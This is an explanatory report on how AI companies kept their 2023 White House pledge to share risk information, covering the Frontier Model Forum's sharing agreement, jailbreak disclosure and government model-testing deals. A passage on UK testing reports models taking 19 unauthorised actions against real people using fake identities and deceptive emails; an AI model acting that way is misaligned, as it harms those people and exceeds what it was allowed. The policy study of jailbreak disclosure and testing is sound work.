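# MIT Technology Review's one-year check on the White House AI information-sharing pledge

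## The promise and the magazine's verdict after one year

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would share information about the risks of AI with one another, governments, academia and civil society. This was the second of eight voluntary promises called the White House commitments. A year later, Melissa Heikkilä graded all eight in the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024). Her grade for information sharing was "more work is needed".

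The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the White House announced their promises on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored all sixteen in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* None of the promises had legal force. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" it had to enforce them, but there was no exact outline of how it could hold a company to account, according to WFDD's report of the interview, *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*. Within days, the law firm WilmerHale described the commitments in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) as broadly worded and without any enforcement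 mechanism, but still the administration's most serious step so far towards regulating AI. Wang and colleagues point out that no one set up a way to monitor what the companies did either.

### Two wordings of Commitment 2

The White House published the information-sharing promise, Commitment 2, in two versions. One is a short bullet in a fact sheet, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces in full as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The other is in a longer White House document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives each commitment a heading and a paragraph of detail.

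| | Fact sheet | Fuller document |
|---|---|---|
| What the companies undertake | They "commit to sharing information" | They "work toward information sharing" and commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" |
| With whom | Other companies, governments, civil society and academia | Other companies and governments; they will also "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate" |
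| About what | Managing AI risks, including best practices for safety, attempts to circumvent safeguards, and technical collaboration | Trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards |
| What the forum is for | No forum mentioned | Developing and adopting shared standards; it "can facilitate" the sharing of information on new capabilities, risks and threats |

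Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and a jailbreak is a way around them.

The fuller document requires a company to establish or join a forum, but it does not firmly require information sharing. The forum's main work is on common standards. It "can" also pass on news of threats, but it may never do so.

A company could join such a body, send staff to the meetings, adopt the standards and still keep every jailbreak it discovers to itself. It would then break the promise in the fact sheet while doing the one definite thing that the fuller document requires. Another company could join no forum but still telephone its rivals, the government and a few university laboratories whenever it learns of a new jailbreak. That would keep the fact sheet's promise but not meet the requirement to join a forum, unless the calls count as a "mechanism", which a generous reader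 might allow. The second case is plausible. Only four of the seven signatories founded the industry's own forum in July 2023, and Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought that the other three might still share information in a limited or ad hoc way.

Early readers of the promise also differed on what it covered. WilmerHale summarised it as an agreement to share standards and best practices, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. Ee and O'Brien thought it also covered findings about how malicious users get around safeguards. They hoped, too, that the White House's endorsement would ease an older worry that antitrust law might limit cooperation on safety between competitors. OpenAI, one of the signatories, seems to have regarded the fuller text as what it had signed,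 since *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces that text and only links to the fact sheet.

The fuller document also has a limit on scope. "Where commitments mention particular models", they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023 (the examples given are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2). The aim was to cover frontier models, meaning those at or beyond the most capable level yet released. This limit probably does not narrow Commitment 2 at all. The paragraphs on red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it fail or do harm), security, rewards for reporting flaws, labelling AI-made content and public reports all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope", but the paragraph on information sharing does not. Read literally, Commitment 2 therefore covered jailbreaks of GPT-4 itself. A company that wanted a narrower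 duty could argue that the paragraph mentions "frontier AI safety" and "frontier capabilities", and that the word "frontier" implies the same limit.

The White House loosened the text further for the eight companies that signed in September. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) requires any sharing through the forum to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The exception for contracts could be wide, since companies negotiate their own contracts. The scope also changed, to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Yet the fact sheet for that round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), still said without qualification that the companies "commit to sharing information", so the two wordings still did not match. The September changes did not alter what the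 original seven companies had promised. Both July versions stayed in place with no deadline, and the companies said they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### How Heikkilä reached her grades

Heikkilä asked all seven original signatories what they had done in the year since. Six answered and Inflection declined to comment. Three outside experts also commented: Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information; Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who later co-wrote the study by Wang and colleagues; and Brandie Nonnecke, director of the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California. The article appeared on 22 July 2024, with an entry and a grade for each commitment. The entry on information sharing opens with the sentence from the fact sheet, so she held the companies to the stricter verb.

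She did not publish a scoring rule, so a reader cannot tell what separates "good" from "more work is needed", how many companies had to do something before it counted, or what she would have accepted as proof. She also graded the signatories as a group, so a company that had joined every organization on her list received the same grade as one that had joined only one.

Most of her material came from the companies, which chose which activities to mention. Nonnecke warned the magazine that these firms are "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated", a remark that CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation* repeats. She was talking about the commitments as a whole, but the remark applies equally to a survey by questionnaire. Hickok was harsher. She saw some good practices in how the companies treated their own products, but *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), a notice from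 her university, quotes her as saying they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and the protection of rights. Bommasani was the expert who commented specifically on the information-sharing promise.

### The evidence under Commitment 2

Heikkilä listed seven bodies and projects under this heading, ranging from a UN committee to a donation of computing power. Some are much stronger evidence than others that anyone shared information about a risk.

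All seven signatories belong to the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a large group of companies, universities and non-profits that NIST set up in February 2024 to help develop AI safety guidelines. The first membership list, from NIST (2024), includes all seven, even Inflection, alongside members as varied as Visa, Bank of America, the New York Public Library and the Free Software Foundation. In its launch announcement, NIST said the group had more than 200 members and would draft guidelines, including on red-teaming, and establish a "new measurement science" for AI safety. Joining is evidence that a company is willing to work on standards, but it is hard to imagine one describing a live jailbreak to so broad a group. All seven companies were still on the list when NIST updated it in October 2026, though this doesn't show what any of them had contributed.

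Three other entries on Heikkilä's list (the Frontier Model Forum, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI) are members of the Consortium. Her seven items are therefore not independent channels, and a company could appear under several of them because of one decision to take part in this kind of work.

The UN advisory body is the weakest item. The UN convened 39 people from 33 countries for twelve months from October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern AI. Google's James Manyika was co-chair, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, were members, according to the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. When Miller (2024) put similar questions to the companies for the news service MLex, in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, they described these people as their representatives.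 But the body's final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), states that members took part in a personal capacity, "not as representatives of their respective organizations". By the UN's account, then, the body was not a company channel, and drafting recommendations on governance is quite different from reporting a dangerous capability. The body recommended an international scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Members of the new panel also serve independently of any government or company, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*.

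Two entries concern support for research and for developers. The National AI Research Resource pilot is a National Science Foundation programme that gives American researchers access to computing power, data and models. Google told Miller that it contributes tools and resources to the pilot, and described the aim as democratising AI research. Academics may well find flaws in AI systems with the help of such resources, but Google is giving universities equipment, not knowledge of risks. Meta again takes part as a member, this time of the AI Alliance, a network of companies, universities and other organisations that it launched with IBM in December 2023 to promote open AI development.

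MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds standard tests for AI, comes closer to what the promise describes. Google worked with it on a benchmark for chatbot safety. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which sorted hazards into 13 categories, had tests for seven of them, and covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant. Bommasani, one of Heikkilä's experts, is among the paper's 96 authors and so had helped to build some of her evidence. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group behind it included technical experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft and academics from Stanford, Columbia and Eindhoven. The full paper, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025),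 followed in April 2025.

This is technical collaboration, which the fact sheet includes, and it extended to academia. Google Research's *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* argued that companies would have to contribute test data, engineers and money to the effort. A shared list of hazards with shared tests is a concrete result, but a company can help write a public test without disclosing the results of its private ones.

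Much the same holds for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members come from industry, academia, civil society and the media. In October 2023 it released guidance for companies on how to deploy foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) and asked the public for comments. Partnership on AI (2023) credited experts from Meta and Microsoft, among others, with helping to write it. A later edition, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), extended the advice to firms that adapt or host models and to those that build applications on them, with particular attention to openly available models. The fact sheet lists "best practices for safety" first among the things to share, and the guidance makes such practices freely available. For civil society this is the best item on the list, though it contains only advice on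 how to behave and no report of what went wrong at a particular company.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, five days after the White House announcement. Amazon and Meta joined later. By founding it, the four companies did what the fuller document asked of them. Bommasani told Heikkilä that working with a non-profit the companies themselves fund may not be in the spirit of the commitments, which were meant to let outsiders in. He also said the Forum could give competitors a place to tell each other about weaknesses in their products, which they do not normally do. His second point seems more important for this promise, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on a rival's, and the rival's own staff are best placed to fix it there. But Heikkilä's article describes companies founding or joining the Forum,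 which does not show that they shared information through it.

### The grade and how far it holds

Heikkilä welcomed the extra sharing as a step in the right direction, but she questioned how much of the companies' advertised activity would change anything and how much was "window dressing". She therefore graded Commitment 2 "more work is needed", the lowest grade she gave to any of the eight commitments. Of the other seven, two received "very good", three received "good", and two also received "more work is needed".

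The grade looks fair when judged against the fact sheet, which she was using. Two of her seven items led to something published that others could use, one supplied computing resources, and the other four were memberships in groups. None documents a company sharing information about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability. But the grade is severe if the fuller document is the standard. Since February 2024 all seven companies, even Inflection, which had stayed silent, had belonged to at least one body that develops standards for AI safety, and that arguably fulfills the only firm duty in the text. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another one-year check, found the same pattern elsewhere in the commitments. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most of their promises, often with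 weak implementation. His example was the promise to reward people for reporting flaws, which was worded so vaguely that even a scheme excluding many problems with the models arguably complied.

In fairness to the companies, they had not promised to publish proof of their sharing. As Wang and colleagues observe, only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to make information public, and a company may lack the authority to reveal by itself what it has told a government or a competitor. A company would also have good reason to keep a warning about a working jailbreak private. Heikkilä's evidence therefore supports a verdict on what the companies could show, but they may have shared information privately without the magazine hearing about it.

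Bommasani also asked whether the companies would have taken the same measures without the commitments. He was asking about all eight, but there is some reason for this doubt in the case of information sharing. The UN itself decided to create its advisory body. The Partnership on AI had existed since 2016. Google Research traced the company's support for MLCommons to principles it had announced in 2018. Even the Forum is ambiguous evidence, because four rivals could hardly have agreed on a new organisation in five days. They must have been planning it before the announcement, perhaps because they knew what they were about to sign. The Consortium is more clearly new, though the government initiated it.

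Four months after Heikkilä, Miller asked the original signatories for an update and received largely the same list: the Forum, the Consortium, the UN body, and the research computing pilot. Inflection sent a general statement from its chief executive, Sean White, which mentioned testing and research on societal risk but not information sharing. Biden administration officials said they were happy with progress. The president's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan, cited as an example of a kept promise the reports that companies publish with new models, which belong to a different commitment. Amazon's answer was more concrete than the others. It said it had helped host a workshop on how AI might contribute to biological threats and another on best practices for outside evaluations of models.

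## Sharing between companies through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 with a mandate to set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. This wording, which the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 repeats, is close to that of Commitment 2. But the Forum had no such mechanism when Heikkilä's review appeared a year after the launch. Its members did not sign an agreement to share information until March 2025.

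### What the Forum did in its first year

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, two months before the review. Six of the seven original signatories of the White House commitments were then members, all except Inflection. The Forum's *Membership* page still lists the same six companies, so none of the nine later signatories has joined. A member must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, disclose how it evaluates and reduces their risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

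Nearly everything the Forum is known to have produced by July 2024 was public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists two issue briefs from before the review, one explaining red-teaming (October 2023) and one on measuring the computing power used in training (May 2024). Two more, on security practices and safety evaluations, came out nine days after Heikkilä's article. The Forum had also appointed an executive director, Chris Meserole, joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium and opened a first round of research grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), that round gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI models. The four founders and several philanthropies funded the grants.

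These are reasonable activities for an industry body, but none of them needs a private channel between competitors. The only confidential exchange the Forum has described from before the agreement is a set of informal briefings. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives Anthropic's publication of several jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users as examples. In both cases, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. It gave no dates, so the briefings may have come before or after the review. They also concerned work that the companies published anyway. Early warning would still have been valuable, because a rival could have fixed the same flaw before attackers read about it, but the Forum did not say whether the notice came before publication.

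### Why rivals hold back

If a company finds a way around its own model's safeguards and suspects that the same trick works on other models, its lawyers may worry that warning rivals could raise problems under competition law. Authorities are suspicious when rivals exchange private details about their products, because this can help the companies avoid competing. A warning about a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and if several companies then held back similar models, that might look like an agreement to restrict supply.

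The company's engineers, by contrast, worry about revealing trade secrets, because explaining why a jailbreak works may require them to describe how their safeguards work. A competitor could use that explanation to improve its own product. A description that lets a rival reproduce the flaw would also let an attacker do so, and each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

In its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum also argued that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties or lawsuits, or if telling a competitor about a near-miss creates a legal duty to report it to the government. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that would prefer not to report.

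### The agreement of March 2025

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The announcement came 20 months after the White House pledge and eight months after Heikkilä's review. The Forum said it had spent the past year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections. Work had therefore probably begun by the time Heikkilä sent her questions, but the companies had no finished mechanism to show her.

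The agreement covers three categories of information, which overlap a good deal with Commitment 2.

| Category | What it covers | Example | Nearest wording in Commitment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | A jailbreak, or data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns) | Attempts to circumvent safeguards |
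| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Technical traces that identify a group of attackers | Attempts to circumvent safeguards, in part |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with developing a biological weapon | Dangerous or emergent capabilities |

The agreement allows members to exchange such information and protects them when they do, but it does not require them to send any warnings.

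The agreement's scope is also narrow, which the Forum says is deliberate. It covers serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A jailbreak useful only for writing scam emails would seem to fall outside it. The fuller White House document also mentioned "trust and safety risks", a term companies usually apply to everyday abuses such as fraud and harassment, but the agreement leaves most of these out. Only members receive information through the agreement, which excludes governments, universities, civil society and Inflection, even though Inflection made the same promise.

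The agreement addresses each obstacle, at least on paper. It limits the exchange to defined safety topics, and the Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance with competition law. To protect trade secrets, the agreement restricts what a recipient may do with the information. The May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models, detecting threats and preparing for incidents. A company may, for instance, use a rival's warning to generate training examples that close a known safety gap, but not to improve its model's general coding ability. To prevent leaks, the Forum relies on its small membership and a confidential technical system for the exchange.

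It is hard to judge how well these protections would hold up in a dispute, because the full agreement is not public and the Forum's summaries do not cover what happens to a member that misuses a rival's information. A private contract also cannot settle what competition law allows. Meserole (2026) said in *The AI Security Landscape*, his written testimony in June to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law permit. Ee and O'Brien had hoped almost three years earlier that the White House's endorsement would ease the antitrust worry, but evidently it had not eased it enough.

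### What members have shared since

The Forum published its progress update on 16 February 2026, almost a year after the agreement. It reported that members had "successfully shared" the kinds of information covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, for example in biology. The May brief also claimed that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across member firms.

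This goes well beyond anything in Heikkilä's list. If the Forum's account is right, rivals are giving each other working examples of attacks on their models, as promised in the 2023 fact sheet. But the update gives no counts, identifies no flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning, and doesn't show whether all six members contributed or only one or two. No outsider has checked the claims. Live jailbreaks have to stay secret, but publishing the number of warnings, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, would help an attacker very little.

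The Forum's plans address some of the gaps in membership. It intends to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build further channels to governments and other interested parties "as needed". It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May 2026 it was still "working to" bring in other companies and "explore" sharing with governments, so neither plan seems to have got far by then.

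Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". The Forum itself had not mentioned this. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. It has many legitimate uses, but the American companies accuse Chinese competitors of doing it in breach of their terms of service.

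The report names the companies and the subject, so it is better evidence that they use the Forum to share information than the Forum's general assurances are. It is less clear whether this is the kind of sharing Commitment 2 was about. Meserole told Congress that distillation is a safety problem because the copy gains the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and anyone can then misuse the copy if its makers release it openly. That is a fair point, but the companies also have an obvious commercial reason to cooperate, since copying hurts all three and benefits an outsider. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak is a harder test of their willingness to cooperate, because it helps a direct competitor fix its product.

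In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards against cyberattacks in Fable 5, a model that Anthropic, another Forum member, had released on 9 June. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the flaw with US officials. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic took the model offline until 1 July.

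Amazon quickly gave Anthropic the kind of warning that the agreement is meant to encourage, but the Forum probably had nothing to do with it. Neither Herrera and Nolan nor Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions the Forum, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, hardly needed an intermediary. What followed may also make companies warier of sharing. The Forum had argued in a brief only a month earlier that fear of regulatory penalties erodes sharing, and a flaw that one member reported to another then led to the withdrawal of a product within days. The limits on use would probably not have restrained Amazon, because it had found the flaw itself and was not passing on a rival's secret.

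Much of the dispute was over how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities, and that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. It began drafting a rating framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Forum later released version 1.0 of its own framework, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, with public comments open until 21 December 2026. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can deploy it and how easily someone could discover it. Anthropic's draft had almost the same four criteria, so the work seems to have moved into the Forum, or at least to have influenced its framework.

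A common scale should make warnings more useful, since a company that receives ten of them needs to know which problem to fix first. The Forum has not yet shown that different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, but says it will test this. Executives from five members, not including Meta, endorsed the framework in the announcement. Meta's absence may mean nothing, but it is one of the few public clues to how evenly the members take part.

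### Doubts about effectiveness and independence

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, noted in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. The February update confirmed that members used the channel, but not how much.

Researchers who look for jailbreaks have made the same point. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the Forum's agreement but asked the companies to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the developers, so he knows the problem first-hand.

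Their article also suggests that many flaws may never reach the Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but the researchers must sign confidentiality agreements that do not clearly let them warn other companies. Google DeepMind and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting schemes, so they may not hear about some that they could otherwise share. A company that receives a report could presumably pass it on through the Forum, but outsiders cannot see whether it does.

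The Forum's best reply is that sharing depends on trust. Competitors will be frank only in a small group with strict rules, and the six members employ the people who can fix these flaws. This is a good reason to keep the shared information secret, but a weaker reason to withhold all figures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center, which has collected reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It coordinates fixes among the affected companies under a temporary embargo, then publishes an advisory. They want a similar independent body for AI that would notify all affected developers at once and publish aggregate figures on jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them.

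The Forum's finances and board partly support Bommasani's doubt about relying on a body that the companies fund. Its annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, small sums for companies of this size. The board has six members, one from each company, and most of them work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's founding announcement promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the annual report does not mention one.

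In its defence, the Forum does not present itself as a watchdog. It calls itself "industry-supported", and Meserole told Congress that it has a policy against lobbying. Some of its money has produced work that outsiders can use. One grant from its safety fund supported the non-profit SecureBio's 322-question test on practical virology, which is available to regulators and academic researchers as well as to companies. Company control may even be an advantage for passing warnings between engineers. But it is a serious weakness for checking whether the companies are keeping their promise, because the only body able to count the warnings answers to those companies.

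The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies, all Forum members, planned a separate standards organisation without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for reporting safety incidents, testing models before release and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided.

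## Sharing with governments

Three months after the seven companies promised to share information with governments, President Biden made part of that sharing compulsory. His executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, and since then federal officials have depended mostly on what the companies agree to share.

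### Compulsory reports under the 2023 order

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing very powerful models or intended to. A developer had to describe its training plans and how it protected training from attack. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and how it kept them secure, and share its red-teaming results. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software flaws, or could replicate itself.

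By default the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered planned training, so companies had to report before a model was finished. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to "compel" these reports. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, from October 2024, confirmed that developers had reported red-team results, training plans and computing clusters. It did not name the developers, so it is unclear how many of the seven reported anything. A signatory with no model near the threshold may have had nothing to report.

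These reports contained much more specific risk information than anything on Heikkilä's list. She was right to leave them out, since a company that hands over test results because the law requires it has not shown that it would have volunteered them. The companies' commitments were to last only until similar regulations came into force, so a developer could argue that the order had replaced this part of the promise. On that reading, though, the promise should have applied again once the order was gone.

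### The Consortium and the UK institute

The AI Safety Institute Consortium, which all seven companies joined voluntarily, does not seem to be a route for confidential warnings. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department described any role for it in receiving private test results. NIST placed it under the US AI Safety Institute, and its guidelines were to cover topics including capability testing, risk management, security and watermarking. Its members, who numbered about 280 by October 2024 according to the Commerce Department, include state and local governments.

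The UK government also relied on the companies' consent. But in February 2024 it set out its "initial thinking" on binding rules for the most powerful models and said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has had substantial access to at least two companies' models. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access on and important safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without the developers' help. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The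 institute then published the results, including the fake identities and deceptive emails the models had used. In this case, giving a government access also informed civil society and academia, which the pledge also covers.

### The staff letter of June 2024

Seven weeks before Heikkilä's article, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the kind of sharing the companies had promised. According to Computer Weekly, they wrote that AI companies had substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily," they added.

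The signatories argued that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only "weak obligations" to share some of this information with governments. These obligations presumably included Biden's order. The signatories wrote that the companies had no obligation to share it with civil society. All three employers were covered by a promise to do so, but the signatories evidently did not count that as an obligation.

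Employees could not easily fill the gap themselves. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, and whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection from retaliation if they went public while no such process existed. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

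OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Its spokesperson cited an anonymous hotline for staff and a safety committee that included board members, and said that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors. That concern is legitimate, but OpenAI gave no example in its reply of risk information it had shared with a government. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond to Computer Weekly.

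The people who wrote the letter were well placed to know, but their testimony does not prove that any company had hidden a particular danger. They could hardly have described one without breaking the agreements they were complaining about. They also wrote that the companies could not "all" be relied upon, which allows that some could be.

### Agreements to test models

On 29 August 2024, five weeks after Heikkilä's review, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would study risks and ways to reduce them, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic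 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

Access to a model has one advantage over a report from its developer, because government testers may find something the developer missed or preferred not to mention. The arrangement also produced results quickly. The Commerce Department said that the institute had completed pre-release testing of one new model by the end of October. But only two of the seven signatories had taken part.

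Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the compulsory reports quarterly. The testing agreements survived the change of government, probably because they had never depended on the order's reporting requirement. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which renegotiated the two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

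CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that had not been released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can also measure capabilities that safeguards would block. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

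This is the best evidence that companies have kept the part of the promise that concerns governments. Testing a model without safeguards reveals far more about whether it could help with a cyberattack than attending a standards meeting does. Four of the original seven companies now have such agreements: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum. NIST has not announced agreements with the other three, Amazon, Meta and Inflection. The total of 40 does not show how many models each company supplied, what the tests found or whether a developer changed anything as a result. The Congressional Research Service similarly criticized the 2024 agreements because they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer.

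### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

The administration became more interested in testing after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the government was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of AI regulation by the think tank CSIS.

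The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was milder. It directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

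Biden's order required documents about a wide range of dangers, including biological weapons, whereas Trump's lets companies submit the model itself, mainly for cybersecurity testing. The government might learn more about each model, but only if the developer volunteers it. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow or if 30 days was too short. It also pointed out that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

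The order also called for a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. That would be closer to the continuous exchange described in Commitment 2 than a single review before release would be. But the Treasury, which was to lead the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

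Officials finished the voluntary review framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August they discussed it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, whose account of its terms relies partly on unnamed sources. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government still had not published the framework.

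The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Officials from several agencies review them in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees may face limits on using the model during the review. Openly released models appear to fall outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that worry US officials most, and it leaves American developers of open models unsure whether they can take part.

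There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a published test would show attackers what to look for and developers what to train for. It is harder to see why the definitions and the list of participants should also be secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticised the arrangement from the opposite direction, calling it "de facto licensing".

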